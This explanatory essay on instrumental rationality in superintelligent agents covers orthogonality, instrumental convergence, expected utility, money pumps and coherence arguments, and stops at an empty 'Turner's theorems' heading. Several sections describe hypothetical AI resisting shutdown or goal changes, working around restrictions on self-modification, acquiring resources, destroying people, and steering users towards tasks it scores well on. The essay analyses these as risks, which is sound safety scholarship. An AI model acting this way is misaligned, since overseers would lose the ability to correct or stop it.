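# Instrumental rationality in superintelligent agents and its consequences for decision making

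## What instrumental rationality is, and what is claimed about superintelligent agents

Instrumental rationality is skill at choosing means to an end, whatever the end is. *Instrumental Rationality*, Jonathan Way's entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a person who has decided to give up smoking. The person shows instrumental rationality by no longer buying cigarettes and spending less time around smokers, and falls short of it by doing nothing about the decision. The end does not have to be a good one, so a burglar who studies the locks before setting out is also instrumentally rational.

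The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) applied the idea to advanced artificial intelligence in *The Superintelligent Will*. He defines instrumental rationality as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general, and uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the same thing. He chose this definition because anyone trying to work out what a powerful system would do needs to know how well it can achieve its goals. Such a system could greatly influence the world even if philosophers would call its conduct neither prudent nor moral.

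### Means, beliefs and ends

Prediction belongs in the definition because a planner has to know what each option would lead to. Instrumental rationality is therefore closely related to accurate belief, but an agent can have accurate beliefs and still act irrationally. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, contrast norms for belief, where the relevant reasons are evidence that a claim is true, with norms for action, where the reasons are whatever makes an act worth doing. They describe someone who correctly judges that it is time to get back to work on a conference paper but reads a mystery novel for another hour. A good planner may also choose to stay ignorant. Bostrom points out that in standard models information has no value to an agent if it will never affect the agent's decisions, and that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. Unless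 an agent happens to value truth for itself, accurate beliefs are useful to it only when they help it achieve its goals.

Philosophers disagree about what instrumental rationality requires. Way sets out the principle that if you intend an end and believe a step is necessary for it, you ought to take that step. This has the unwelcome implication that a student who intends to pass a class, and believes she can pass only by cheating, ought to cheat. An alternative principle forbids only the combination of intending the end, believing the step necessary and not taking it, so the student could also comply by giving up on passing. Bostrom's definition avoids this disagreement because it describes a skill rather than a duty. Under his definition, a student who passes by cheating has chosen an effective means, whether or not she ought to have cheated.

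The sociologist Max Weber (1947), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, drew a distinction that partly overlaps with this one. He sorted social action into four types: instrumentally rational, value-rational, emotional and habitual. The last two matter little here. People act value-rationally when they consciously believe some form of conduct is right in itself and follow it whatever its prospects of success. Weber's examples are people who do what duty, honour, loyalty or a religious call seems to them to require, regardless of the harm to themselves. Weintraub and Soares (2005), in *Weber on social action, rationality, & political ethics*, a university course handout, explain that value rationality tends to prescribe some means and prohibit others, whereas a person who is purely instrumentally rational considers only which means work. For example, an official who will not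 lie to save her own policy, even when the lie would succeed, is value-rational.

Weber's instrumental type is wider than Bostrom's, however. Weber's actor weighs the means, the side effects and the relative importance of different ends, while Bostrom's definition doesn't require weighing ends. For example, Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. By his standard, it is instrumentally rational if it plans well. On Weber's scheme, it is closer to the value-rational type, because it pursues a single absolute end without considering what else is lost. Weber's translator remarks that over the course of the work Weber drifted towards the narrower usage, in which the term refers mainly to the choice of means, as it does in writing on AI.

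Other philosophers think reason does more than serve our ends. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe realist views on which facts about what we have reason to do hold before we start deliberating. On such a view, an agent can plan perfectly towards a worthless end and still have made a mistake of reason. David Hume took the opposite view in the eighteenth century when he called reason the "slave of the passions". Way discusses a modern position related to Hume's, on which the principles of instrumental rationality are the only principles of practical rationality. An uncomfortable consequence of this position is that being moral is rational only when it is a good means to one's ends.

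Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a case, quoted by Bostrom, in which someone plans well for ends that are not sensible. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he does not care at all about what will happen to him on any future Tuesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone, but when planning ahead he always prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on another day. Suppose he needs an operation and can have it with an anaesthetic on Monday, followed by a slight ache, or without one on Tuesday. Given what he cares about, he is right to choose Tuesday, and right to check the surgeon's calendar, rearrange his work and book transport to get that slot.

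Parfit thought a preference like this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because his point holds either way. The man's means-ends reasoning could be faultless, so an agent can plan well while pursuing a strange end. The example is imaginary, so it shows that this combination is conceivable but gives no reason to think it common.

### Superintelligent agents and the orthogonality thesis

A superintelligent agent is a system that pursues goals and far exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. No such agent exists, so every claim about one is either an argument from general principles or an extrapolation from people and weaker machines.

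Two kinds of goal need separate names. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps towards a final goal. Bostrom's homely example of an instrumental goal is the tax return. Hardly anyone wants a completed tax return for itself, but people fill them in because doing so averts trouble that would get in the way of things they do want. He uses the example to warn against the word "drive", since nobody feels an urge to file taxes, and a machine could likewise pursue an instrumental goal without anything resembling a craving. (That agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals is a further claim, known as instrumental convergence.)

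Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. The name comes from geometry. If intelligence and final goals are the perpendicular axes of a graph, then according to the thesis nearly every point on the graph represents an agent that could exist, including a superintelligent one that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

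His main reason is that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal. The search needs a goal, but nothing in the search determines which one.

Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent agent might not recognize what is good, or might recognize it without being moved to pursue it. Hume's theory of motivation supports this, since it holds that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if beliefs can motivate, he argues, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without having the relevant beliefs. A system might even be built so differently from humans that it has nothing corresponding to their beliefs and desires. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully comprehends them, an agent could be a superb planner and lack the faculty needed for that comprehension.

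Much of this last reply's strength comes from Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence. A moral realist could answer that a system which outperforms people in virtually all domains would also outperform them at moral reasoning. That seems a fair objection to the idea of a superintelligence that doesn't understand ethics. It is a weaker objection to the thesis as a whole, because predicting which moral arguments people will find convincing, or even constructing better ones, is different from caring about the conclusions. The realist still has to show that a highly capable system cannot understand moral conclusions without caring about them.

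Bostrom admits some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated set of motivations, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds a more important caveat in a footnote: the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and does not imply that it would be easy in practice to build a superintelligent agent with some chosen goal. Nor can we infer from it which goals real systems are likely to have. Bostrom does think that a machine devoted to computing the decimals of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare, but that is a separate guess about engineering, made in 2012. Developers now train their leading systems on vast quantities of human writing and then on feedback about their behaviour. Experiments are needed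 to find out which goals that process favours, if it produces stable goals at all. If the thesis is right, we can't take reassurance from the thought that anything clever enough would be bound to want good things.

### Expected utility and a flood

Decision theory offers a precise way to say what it is to choose well given a goal. The expected utility of an act is the value of each of its possible outcomes, weighted by that outcome's probability and summed:

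$$EU(A) = \sum_{o \in O} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here *A* is the act, *O* is the set of possible outcomes, *P_A(o)* is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent does *A*, and *U(o)* is the utility of that outcome, a number representing how strongly the agent prefers it. The rule is to choose the act with the highest total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. Suppose the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, with the same forecast and order of preference. Taking the umbrella is then worth 4, and leaving it is worth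 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The right choice changes because the walker minds getting wet less, relative to carrying the umbrella, even though the quality of the reasoning is the same.

Utility in this sense represents whatever the agent prefers, including unselfish preferences such as giving money to charity rather than spending it on dinners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility theory, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), presents expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality but lists four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. A separate argument is needed to establish whether an advanced agent would in fact behave as though it maximised expected utility.

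A system can apply the formula correctly and still make a bad decision if its utility function leaves out something important. Suppose a system must choose between two flood plans whose outcomes are certain, so every probability is 1. Plan 1 saves 900 homes, and no one dies. Plan 2 saves 1,000 homes, but five people die. If the utility function counts only homes, plan 1 scores 900 and plan 2 scores 1,000, so the system correctly picks plan 2.

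The system's choice of plan 2 is correct by its own objective. It has forecast both outcomes accurately, including the five deaths, and made no arithmetic error, but its objective gives no weight to the deaths. If each life lost counted as much as *w* homes, plan 2 would score 1,000 − 5*w*, which is less than 900 when *w* is greater than 20. Anyone who thinks a life is worth more than twenty homes would therefore prefer plan 1. Better forecasting would not change the system's choice, and neither would teaching it that people care about lives, unless that concern became part of its utility function.

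The flood system has a misdirected objective, meaning one that differs from what the people responsible for it want. This could have happened through bad specification or faulty learning. In the first case, the officials told the system to maximise the number of homes saved, perhaps because homes are easy to count, and so gave it a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they really wanted. In the second, they correctly rewarded the system for saving both homes and lives, but in every past flood they trained it on, the plan that saved the most homes also saved the most lives. A system that had learned to count only homes would earn the same rewards as one that had learned to count both, and nobody would see the difference until a flood in which the two goals conflicted. Rereading the instructions carefully might reveal bad specification, but it wouldn't reveal faulty learning, because the instructions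 would contain no error.

A misdirected objective also differs from a wicked one. A system that faithfully carries out a criminal's wishes may do terrible harm, but its objective is exactly what the person responsible for it wanted.

### Three claims

Worry about superintelligent agents often runs together three claims that could be true or false separately.

- **A superintelligent agent would be highly instrumentally rational.** If "intelligence" just means instrumental rationality, as it roughly does for Bostrom, this is close to true by definition. If it means outperforming people in virtually all domains, the claim has real content, because a system might answer every question better than any expert and still pursue its goals inconsistently. Bostrom himself allows that an agent could be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain.

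- **That rationality would shape decisions with large consequences.** This depends partly on what such an agent would choose and partly on people, who may or may not hand decisions over to it or follow its advice.

- **Competence would enlarge the effects of a mistaken objective.** A clumsy version of the flood system might misjudge the water and choose plan 1 by accident, sparing the five people its objective ignores. But it might also misjudge the water and drown fifty. Incompetence does harm of its own, so the claim needs more than the observation that a skilled agent gets what it aims at. It has to show that, when the aim is wrong, skill does more damage than blundering would have done.

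## Why a superintelligent agent is expected to be instrumentally rational

There are four main arguments that a superintelligent agent would be instrumentally rational. They are based on the meaning of "intelligence", what a system would do if it could rewrite itself, how developers and markets choose between systems, and the losses an agent with inconsistent preferences can suffer.

People use these arguments to reach two conclusions. The weaker one is that a superintelligent agent would be very good at reaching its goals. The other, much stronger, is that it would be a single-minded maximiser, which ranks every possible outcome on one scale and always chooses the act with the highest expected score. A good surgeon fits the first description but is far from fitting the second. She plans operations well and notices when a plan is failing, but she has never ranked all the ways her life could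 go, and she goes home at six even if staying until seven would do a little more good.

### The argument from definition

Bostrom's definition of intelligence makes it almost true by definition that a superintelligent agent is instrumentally rational, so the claim is no evidence about what engineers will build. If a laboratory built a brilliant system that could never settle on a project, someone using his definition could decline to call it superintelligent.

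A more useful version of the argument starts from performance. Forecasting, planning and finding flaws in plans are cognitive tasks, so a system that far exceeded people in virtually all domains would presumably exceed them at these. It would then have the components of instrumental rationality, but they might not work together, just as a person can write excellent advice about saving money and still spend her own wages in a week. The argument therefore supports most of the weak conclusion, but it doesn't support the strong one, since even the best human planners are not maximisers.

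### The argument from self-improvement

AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) that systems which improve themselves would converge on a design drawn from John von Neumann's work on economics. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he extended the claim to sufficiently advanced systems of any design. He argued that these systems would tend to model and improve their own operation, and that self-improving systems would then clarify their goals and express them as utility functions. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

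Suppose a system is trying to cure a disease and can read and edit its own code. It notices that it spends a third of its computing time rechecking results it will never use, and it predicts that it would find the cure sooner without this habit. Editing its code is then a good means to its goal, just like running another experiment. If it keeps starting and abandoning projects because its ranking of treatments changes, it also has a reason to settle on one ranking. The system can therefore have reason to make itself more rational without being told to, as long as it starts out rational enough to see the benefit.

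In his talk on the paper, published as Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro imagines designers trying to prevent self-improvement by giving a system a kind of revulsion at changing its own code. He expects the system to treat the revulsion as a problem to solve. It might build other agents to do the computations that the revulsion stops it from doing, or add a second layer of software on top of the first and edit only that. He concludes that preventing self-improvement is "a hopeless task". But his example blocks only one way of improving and leaves the system's desire to improve in place. A system that didn't want to improve itself, or that wanted its designers to approve every change, would not have that reason to look for a way around the restriction.

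In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) raises a different difficulty. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is training its own successor. To give the successor a consistent ranking, the system has to drop one of these preferences. If it makes a successor that prefers A to C, the successor will use resources to get A rather than C. The present system prefers C, so by its own standards those resources would be used to make the world worse. It may therefore prefer to leave the inconsistency alone.

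This is an obstacle to the claim that self-improvement would make an agent's preferences more consistent, but not to the claim that it would speed up the agent's searches and sharpen its forecasts, because those changes help with almost any goal. Omohundro's argument therefore supports the weak conclusion well, provided the system can edit itself and predict the effects of its edits. It supports the strong conclusion only where the agent gains more from consistency than it loses by giving up something it now cares about.

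### The argument from selection

A system can become more competent without improving itself, because other people can improve it. Bales describes three forces that would push advanced systems towards competence: developers work to make them more capable, the most capable systems survive while weaker ones disappear, and AI helps to build better AI. Suppose two companies each offer a hospital an agent for planning staff rotas. One agent finishes the rota, and the other regularly goes off task halfway through. The hospital buys the first, and its developer uses the revenue to build the next version. After many such rounds, the systems still in use are those that reach the goals their buyers set, whether or not anyone understands how they do it.

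This is the strongest of the four arguments for the weak conclusion, because the pressure it describes already exists. It is doubtful that the same pressure would produce a maximiser, because competition removes a flaw only if the flaw is a greater disadvantage than the effort of fixing it.

Bales gives the example of a three-person company board on which Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's ranking can be consistent, but a majority will prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies compete ruthlessly and still decide by majority vote, so either the inconsistency rarely hurts them or voting has benefits that make up for it. Democracies also reverse their priorities when governments change, and some do well in competition with other states. Companies and democracies are groups of people, so the comparison with machines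 is loose, but it counts against the assumption that strong competition eliminates every inconsistency. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also cites economic work in which competitive markets protect people whose preferences don't fit expected utility theory.

Developers might select against maximising. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes training systems with absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts however much good they would do. One way is to punish a system for taking risks even when they turn out well. If a painkiller cures headaches but has a 50% chance of killing the patient, the developer punishes the system for prescribing it, even when the patient recovers. Another way is to split the system in two, with one part proposing acts and the other vetoing any that are too dangerous. Either way, breaking the constraint never earns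 more reward, so training doesn't teach the system to abandon it. Barrington admits that such a system would still be motivated to look for loopholes in its duties, so the constraints would only work if developers specified them well.

### Four axioms and a theorem

Only the argument from exploitation is meant to establish the strong conclusion directly. It rests on a theorem about preferences that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944.

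The theorem concerns prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. Going out without an umbrella might be the prospect of a 0.2 chance of staying dry and a 0.8 chance of getting wet. Write *X* ≽ *Y* if the agent likes *X* at least as much as *Y*, and *X* ≻ *Y* if it strictly prefers *X*. Write *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Z* for the prospect of getting *X* with probability *p* and *Z* otherwise, where *p* lies strictly between 0 and 1. The four axioms are:

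- Completeness: for any *X* and *Y*, either *X* ≽ *Y* or *Y* ≽ *X*, or both. The agent can compare any two prospects, even if it is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if *X* ≽ *Y* and *Y* ≽ *Z*, then *X* ≽ *Z*.
- Continuity: if *X* ≻ *Y* ≻ *Z*, then some gamble between *X* and *Z* is better than *Y*, and some other gamble between them is worse. Nothing is so bad that the agent would refuse even the tiniest risk of it for the sake of something better.
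- Independence: if *X* ≻ *Y*, then *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Z* ≻ *pY* + (1 − *p*)*Z* for every *Z* and every *p*. Adding the same chance of some third thing to both sides doesn't change the preference.

The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *U* for which

$$X \succeq Y \iff \sum_{o} P_X(o)\,U(o) \;\geq\; \sum_{o} P_Y(o)\,U(o).$$

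The agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, though it need not calculate it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, illustrates a related point in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* with a hospital administrator named Robert, who has $100 million to spend and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If Robert does save as many as he can, and each option is small compared with his budget, there will be a figure, say $500,000 per life, such that he has accepted the options that save lives for less and rejected the ones that cost more. This is true even if he finds it repugnant to put a price on a life. If there were no such figure, he could have saved more people by moving money from some options to others.

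The theorem doesn't show that any agent actually satisfies the axioms. The usual argument for expecting agents to satisfy them is that an agent which violates them will lose things it values and get nothing in return.

### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay £1 to swap any of these for one it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A and £1, then B for C and £1, then A for B and £1. The agent accepts each trade because it prefers what it is offered. It ends up with A again but £3 poorer, and the trader can repeat this sequence of trades, which is called a money pump.

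An agent with circular preferences can lose even without a trader to exploit it. Yudkowsky repeats Omohundro's example of someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. That person would waste a lot of time taking taxis between the three cities, because wherever they were, they would prefer to be in another.

Violations of independence are harder to spot, but Yudkowsky describes a pump for them too. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, and also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function allows both. If we set the utility of winning nothing at 0, the first preference requires

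$$U(\$1\text{m}) > 0.9\,U(\$5\text{m}),$$

and the second requires 0.45 *U*($5m) > 0.5 *U*($1m), which is the same as 0.9 *U*($5m) > *U*($1m).

Yudkowsky shows how someone could exploit this with a coin toss and a switch that has two settings, A and B. On heads, the player gets nothing. On tails, the player gets $1 million for certain if the switch is at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million if it is at B. Before the toss, A gives a 50% chance of $1 million and B gives a 45% chance of $5 million, so the player pays a penny to move the switch from A to B. If the coin lands tails, the player now prefers the certain $1 million and pays another penny to move the switch back. Leaving the switch at A would have saved the player one penny on heads and two on tails.

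An agent that looks ahead can escape these simple versions. In the example of three trades at £1 each, the agent can foresee that if it ever holds B, it will pay to swap it for A, so accepting B means ending up with A and £3 less. It prefers C to A, so it makes the first trade and refuses the second, having spent £1 to get something it prefers. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson therefore sets a stricter test in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He requires a situation in which otherwise rational agents pay for something they could have kept for free, even though they knew in advance what decisions they were facing. That is the relevant test for a superintelligent agent, which would presumably look ahead.

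Bales breaks the argument into three premises. The first, Exploitability, is that an agent violating any of the four axioms is open to a sure loss. The second, Avoidance, is that advanced AI will not be open to such losses. Together, these two imply that advanced AI will behave as if it maximised expected utility. The third, Informativeness, is that knowing this would help us predict what the AI will do. Bales rejects all three premises, though he thinks a weaker claim holds in each case.

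### Exploitability: the gaps at continuity and completeness

Nobody has found a money pump for continuity. To see why, consider an agent that prefers a holiday abroad (A) to staying at home (B), but will not accept any risk of death (C) to have the holiday. It prefers B to *p*A + (1 − *p*)C for every probability *p* below 1. Suppose it also prefers A⁻, the same holiday with a penny less to spend, to B. Then it prefers A⁻ to every gamble between A and C, so it will pay a penny to remove any risk of death, whether one in ten or one in ten billion.

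That may be extravagant, but paying the penny removes a risk that might have killed the agent. The agent does not face a certain loss, so this is not a money pump, and Bales calls it quasi-exploitation. He also doubts that swindlers could profit from it. Someone who offers an infinite benefit for £100 may be lying, and an agent that wants infinite benefits will consider whether it could spend the £100 on a better way of getting them.

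The dispute over completeness matters more, because Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacks completeness in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He begins by distinguishing indifference from what he calls a preferential gap, which completeness rules out. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains an extra dollar. But someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar.

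The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents with such gaps, and Gustafsson developed it. Suppose the agent has the egg and a dollar, and a trader offers the album for both. The agent has no preference either way, so it might accept. The trader then offers the egg alone for the album. Again the agent has no preference, so it might accept, and it ends up with the egg but without the dollar.

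Thornley answers that the agent can avoid the loss by never choosing an option it considers strictly worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg and the dollar, it keeps the album rather than accept the egg alone. The agent doesn't consider this a worse outcome, because it has no preference between the album and the egg.

Thornley shows that the policy can never force the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down A in order to choose later between B and C, and B is worse than A, so the policy requires it to choose C. This would go against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and the agent would have kept A because both later options were worse.

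A defender of completeness has two good replies. The first rests on a principle that Gustafsson uses, called Decision-Tree Separability, which says that options that are no longer available don't affect what it is rational to choose now. The agent holding the album faces a choice between an album and an egg, so a dollar it can no longer have should make no difference. If the principle is right, Thornley's policy is irrational, even though it works. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead take the policy's success as a reason to doubt the principle. Thornley's position seems stronger for predicting AI, because a system that avoids every loss by remembering what it turned down has no obvious reason to change its behavior, as it would if it were losing money.

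The second reply is that an agent following the policy behaves as though its preferences were complete. Once it has swapped the egg and the dollar for the album, it treats the album as better than the egg alone, and an observer might well conclude that it has a complete ranking. Bales suspects in a footnote that the money pump for completeness does succeed for his purposes, since he wants to model behaviour rather than what goes on inside the system. But the agent's ranking depends on the order in which the trader made the offers, so we would need to know its past trades as well as its utility function to predict what it would do.

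A commenter on Thornley's post objected that coherence theorems do exist, and proved one. Suppose an agent has a price for moving between any two states of the world, and no round trip ever loses it money overall. If it would pay to move from A to B and from B to C, then it must demand money to move from C back to A, because otherwise the three moves would be a money pump. The commenter acknowledged that the theorem assumes completeness by giving the agent a price for every move. It also rules out only cycles of strict preference, which is less than the transitivity axiom requires. Thornley and the commenter ended up agreeing about the mathematics but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

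### Avoidance: would an advanced agent remove every inconsistency?

Even a perfect set of money pumps would show only that an inconsistent agent could lose. It loses only if someone knows about the inconsistency, wants to exploit it and has the right goods to offer. Bales adds that people rarely cheat each other with money pumps. They lie, threaten or use information the other side doesn't have, and these methods work just as well against an agent with consistent preferences. A developer trying to protect an AI trader from being cheated might do better to teach it about fraud than to make its preferences consistent.

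Greater intelligence may even make consistency harder. Bales cites findings that many animals come close to satisfying the axioms, while humans violate them. An agent with a detailed picture of the world can care about finer distinctions, so its preferences can conflict in more ways.

Consistency also takes computation. Suppose an agent must make 30 yes-or-no decisions, and the value of each depends on all the others. There are 2³⁰ possible plans, about a billion, and a computer can check them all. With 300 such decisions there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A machine twice as fast could handle only one more decision in the same time. Clever methods avoid exhaustive search for many problems, but not all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a result by Camara (2022) that agents can compute choices satisfying the axioms in a reasonable time for certain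 simple kinds of utility function, but not for a large class of others. An agent with a utility function in that class must either violate the axioms to approximately maximise it, or satisfy the axioms and give up on getting close to the best result.

Bounded rationality is the study of how to decide well with limited time, memory and computing power. People cope with these limits partly by satisficing, which means accepting an option that is good enough rather than searching for the best. A superintelligent agent would still have limits, though far wider than ours, and it would probably face harder problems. Spending effort on perfect consistency could then be a poor way to reach its goals. In such cases, an instrumentally rational agent would have reason not to maximise exactly.

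Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but he replies that we might not be able to tell that a machine falls short of it. If a machine is incoherent only where the problem is too hard for it, the problem will be too hard for us as well, and the machine will look coherent to us. This makes the claim more plausible but also narrower, since it now concerns only the mistakes that people can notice. Bales reaches a similar position. He expects pressure on advanced AI to move it closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations that come up often or where exploitation is a serious risk, but he doesn't claim that it will get very close.

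### Informativeness: any behaviour maximises something

Bales argues that knowing a future system would always behave as if it maximised expected utility would not help us predict what it would do. He describes someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The person may have wanted a banana at first, then a carrot, and then an apple, in which case they spent three pennies on exactly what they wanted, even though the trades look like a money pump.

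We can describe any behaviour as maximising a utility function. If we define a function that gives 1 to exactly what the agent does and 0 to everything else, the agent maximises it perfectly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, among others, with the point that this covers even an "agent" that does nothing.

It also creates a problem for the money pumps, since we can call a series of trades a loss only if we already know what the agent wants. Yudkowsky's examples include this information. In one, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange. If she likes apples and doesn't enjoy trading for its own sake, she has done worse than if she hadn't traded at all. So the argument can rule out some behaviour, but only given a premise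 about what the agent values.

Bales suggests two ways to find such a premise. Researchers could study the goals that current training methods tend to produce, assuming that future methods will be similar, or they could argue that advanced systems will have fairly simple utility functions because simple ones are easier to compute. Either might work, but the exploitation argument has lost its original appeal, which was that it seemed to predict the behaviour of advanced AI from almost no assumptions, without any knowledge of how engineers would build it. The commenter on Thornley's post similarly argued that coherence theorems alone can't establish that AI is dangerous, because someone also has to show that it will pursue goals, though the commenter thought there were plausible arguments for that.

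### From a skilled agent to a single-minded one

The strong conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the exploitation argument, which supports a tendency towards consistency but doesn't guarantee it. Designers could also resist this tendency. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that a safe assistant would need to handle preferences that violate both completeness and continuity. People who have to choose between things they can't compare will sometimes reverse their choices, and an assistant that assumes their preferences are complete will mistake this for irrationality. An instruction to shut down should outrank any amount of success at the task, which violates continuity. The money pumps are weakest for these two axioms. An agent built this way could be hard to exploit without being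 a maximiser, although a developer under commercial pressure might not choose to build it.

An agent can also be consistent within each task without having consistent preferences about the world as a whole. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this local coherence and think we want tools to behave this way. A route planner, for example, can rank every road between two towns and have no preference about anything else. They warn that local coherence is difficult to preserve in a general assistant. If its designers score each task separately and it tries to maximise the total, its narrow preferences combine into a single broad one, which gives it an incentive to steer users towards tasks on which it scores well.

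An agent that satisfied all four axioms could still care about many things. Its utility function could give weight to health, fairness and friendship, and give less weight to each as the agent gets more of it. Robert would satisfy the axioms if he valued children and grandparents at some consistent rate, and so would a machine that wanted only paperclips. Showing that a consistent agent would be obsessed with one thing requires a separate argument about which goals training would produce, and none of the four arguments provides it.

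## What such an agent would tend to choose, whatever its goal

Bostrom thinks we can partly predict what a superintelligent agent would do without knowing its final goal, even if almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, as the orthogonality thesis holds. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, some instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, a novelist, a missionary and a drug dealer want very different things, but all of them can use money and try to stay alive.

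Bostrom expects the thesis to apply better to more intelligent agents, since they are more likely to notice what would be useful to them. The thesis doesn't predict how they would get it, and a superintelligent agent might use methods that no person has thought of.

### Bostrom's list

Survival is the most obvious of the five goals on Bostrom's list. An agent whose final goal is partly about the future can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists then, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own life.

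Such an agent also has a reason to keep its final goals. If an agent wants paperclips and someone changes it to want staples, there will be fewer paperclips, which is worse by the agent's present standards. For software, keeping its goals may matter more than survival, because a program that has copied itself loses little when one copy disappears, as long as the other copies want the same thing.

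An agent may sometimes have reason to change its final goals. Suppose two agents would gain from a deal in which one delivers today and the other pays tomorrow. The first won't deliver unless it trusts the second to pay. If the second can make keeping its promises a final goal, and let the first check that it has done so, it gets the deal. An agent might also change its goals because others want it to, because it wants to become more compassionate, for example, or because part of its utility function takes up more storage than it is likely to be worth. People sometimes do something similar when they decide to have a child, knowing that they will come to love the child for its own sake.

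An agent would tend to seek better cognition because it leads to better decisions, but only when its benefits outweigh the resources it uses. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials, though this benefit also depends on the agent. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have had good instrumental reasons, since the looms made their skills worthless.

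Finally, such an agent would tend to acquire resources, because almost any project can use matter and energy. Bostrom argues that an agent with advanced technology could gather them with very little effort. Once it could build a spacecraft that makes copies of itself, a single launch could start colonising a large part of the universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to compute better plans for the planet or to defend it. Expansion might not be worth the effort for an agent without such technology, and a latecomer might find that its rivals had already taken everything. Bostrom admits that the presence of rivals complicates the argument in ways nobody fully understands.

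An agent that seeks resources and tries to keep running could come into conflict with people, who also need resources and can switch machines off. An agent that wanted only to compute digits of pi might cooperate with people as long as cooperation produced more digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying them, it would have no reason not to.

### A small decision tree

A simple example shows how an agent could tend to avoid shutdown without any desire for survival. Suppose the agent must go either left, where it shuts down, or right, where it can choose to run a factory, a library or a farm. We know nothing about what it wants, so we treat every ranking of these four outcomes as equally likely and ignore ties.

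An agent that looks ahead will go right unless shutting down is its favourite outcome. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the favourite, so it goes right with probability 3/4. With *k* outcomes on the right, the probability is

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{k}{k+1},$$

which is 90% for nine outcomes and 99% for ninety-nine. The agent usually avoids shutdown simply because most of the things it might want are on the other side.

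The result changes once training shapes the agent's goals. Suppose its developers train it to prefer shutting down, and this works with probability *q*. If it fails, the ranking is still random. The agent then goes right with probability

$$(1-q)\,\frac{k}{k+1}.$$

If *q* is 0.9, this is 7.5% with three outcomes on the right and 9.9% with ninety-nine. Adding more outcomes can never raise it above 10%, so the reliability of the training now matters far more than the number of options.

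Training can also have the opposite effect. If the developers reward the agent only for running the factory, and it learns to want exactly that, it will go right every time. The probability can therefore be above or below 3/4. That figure is the right estimate for someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals, but the people who trained it would know something about them.

### Turner's theorems

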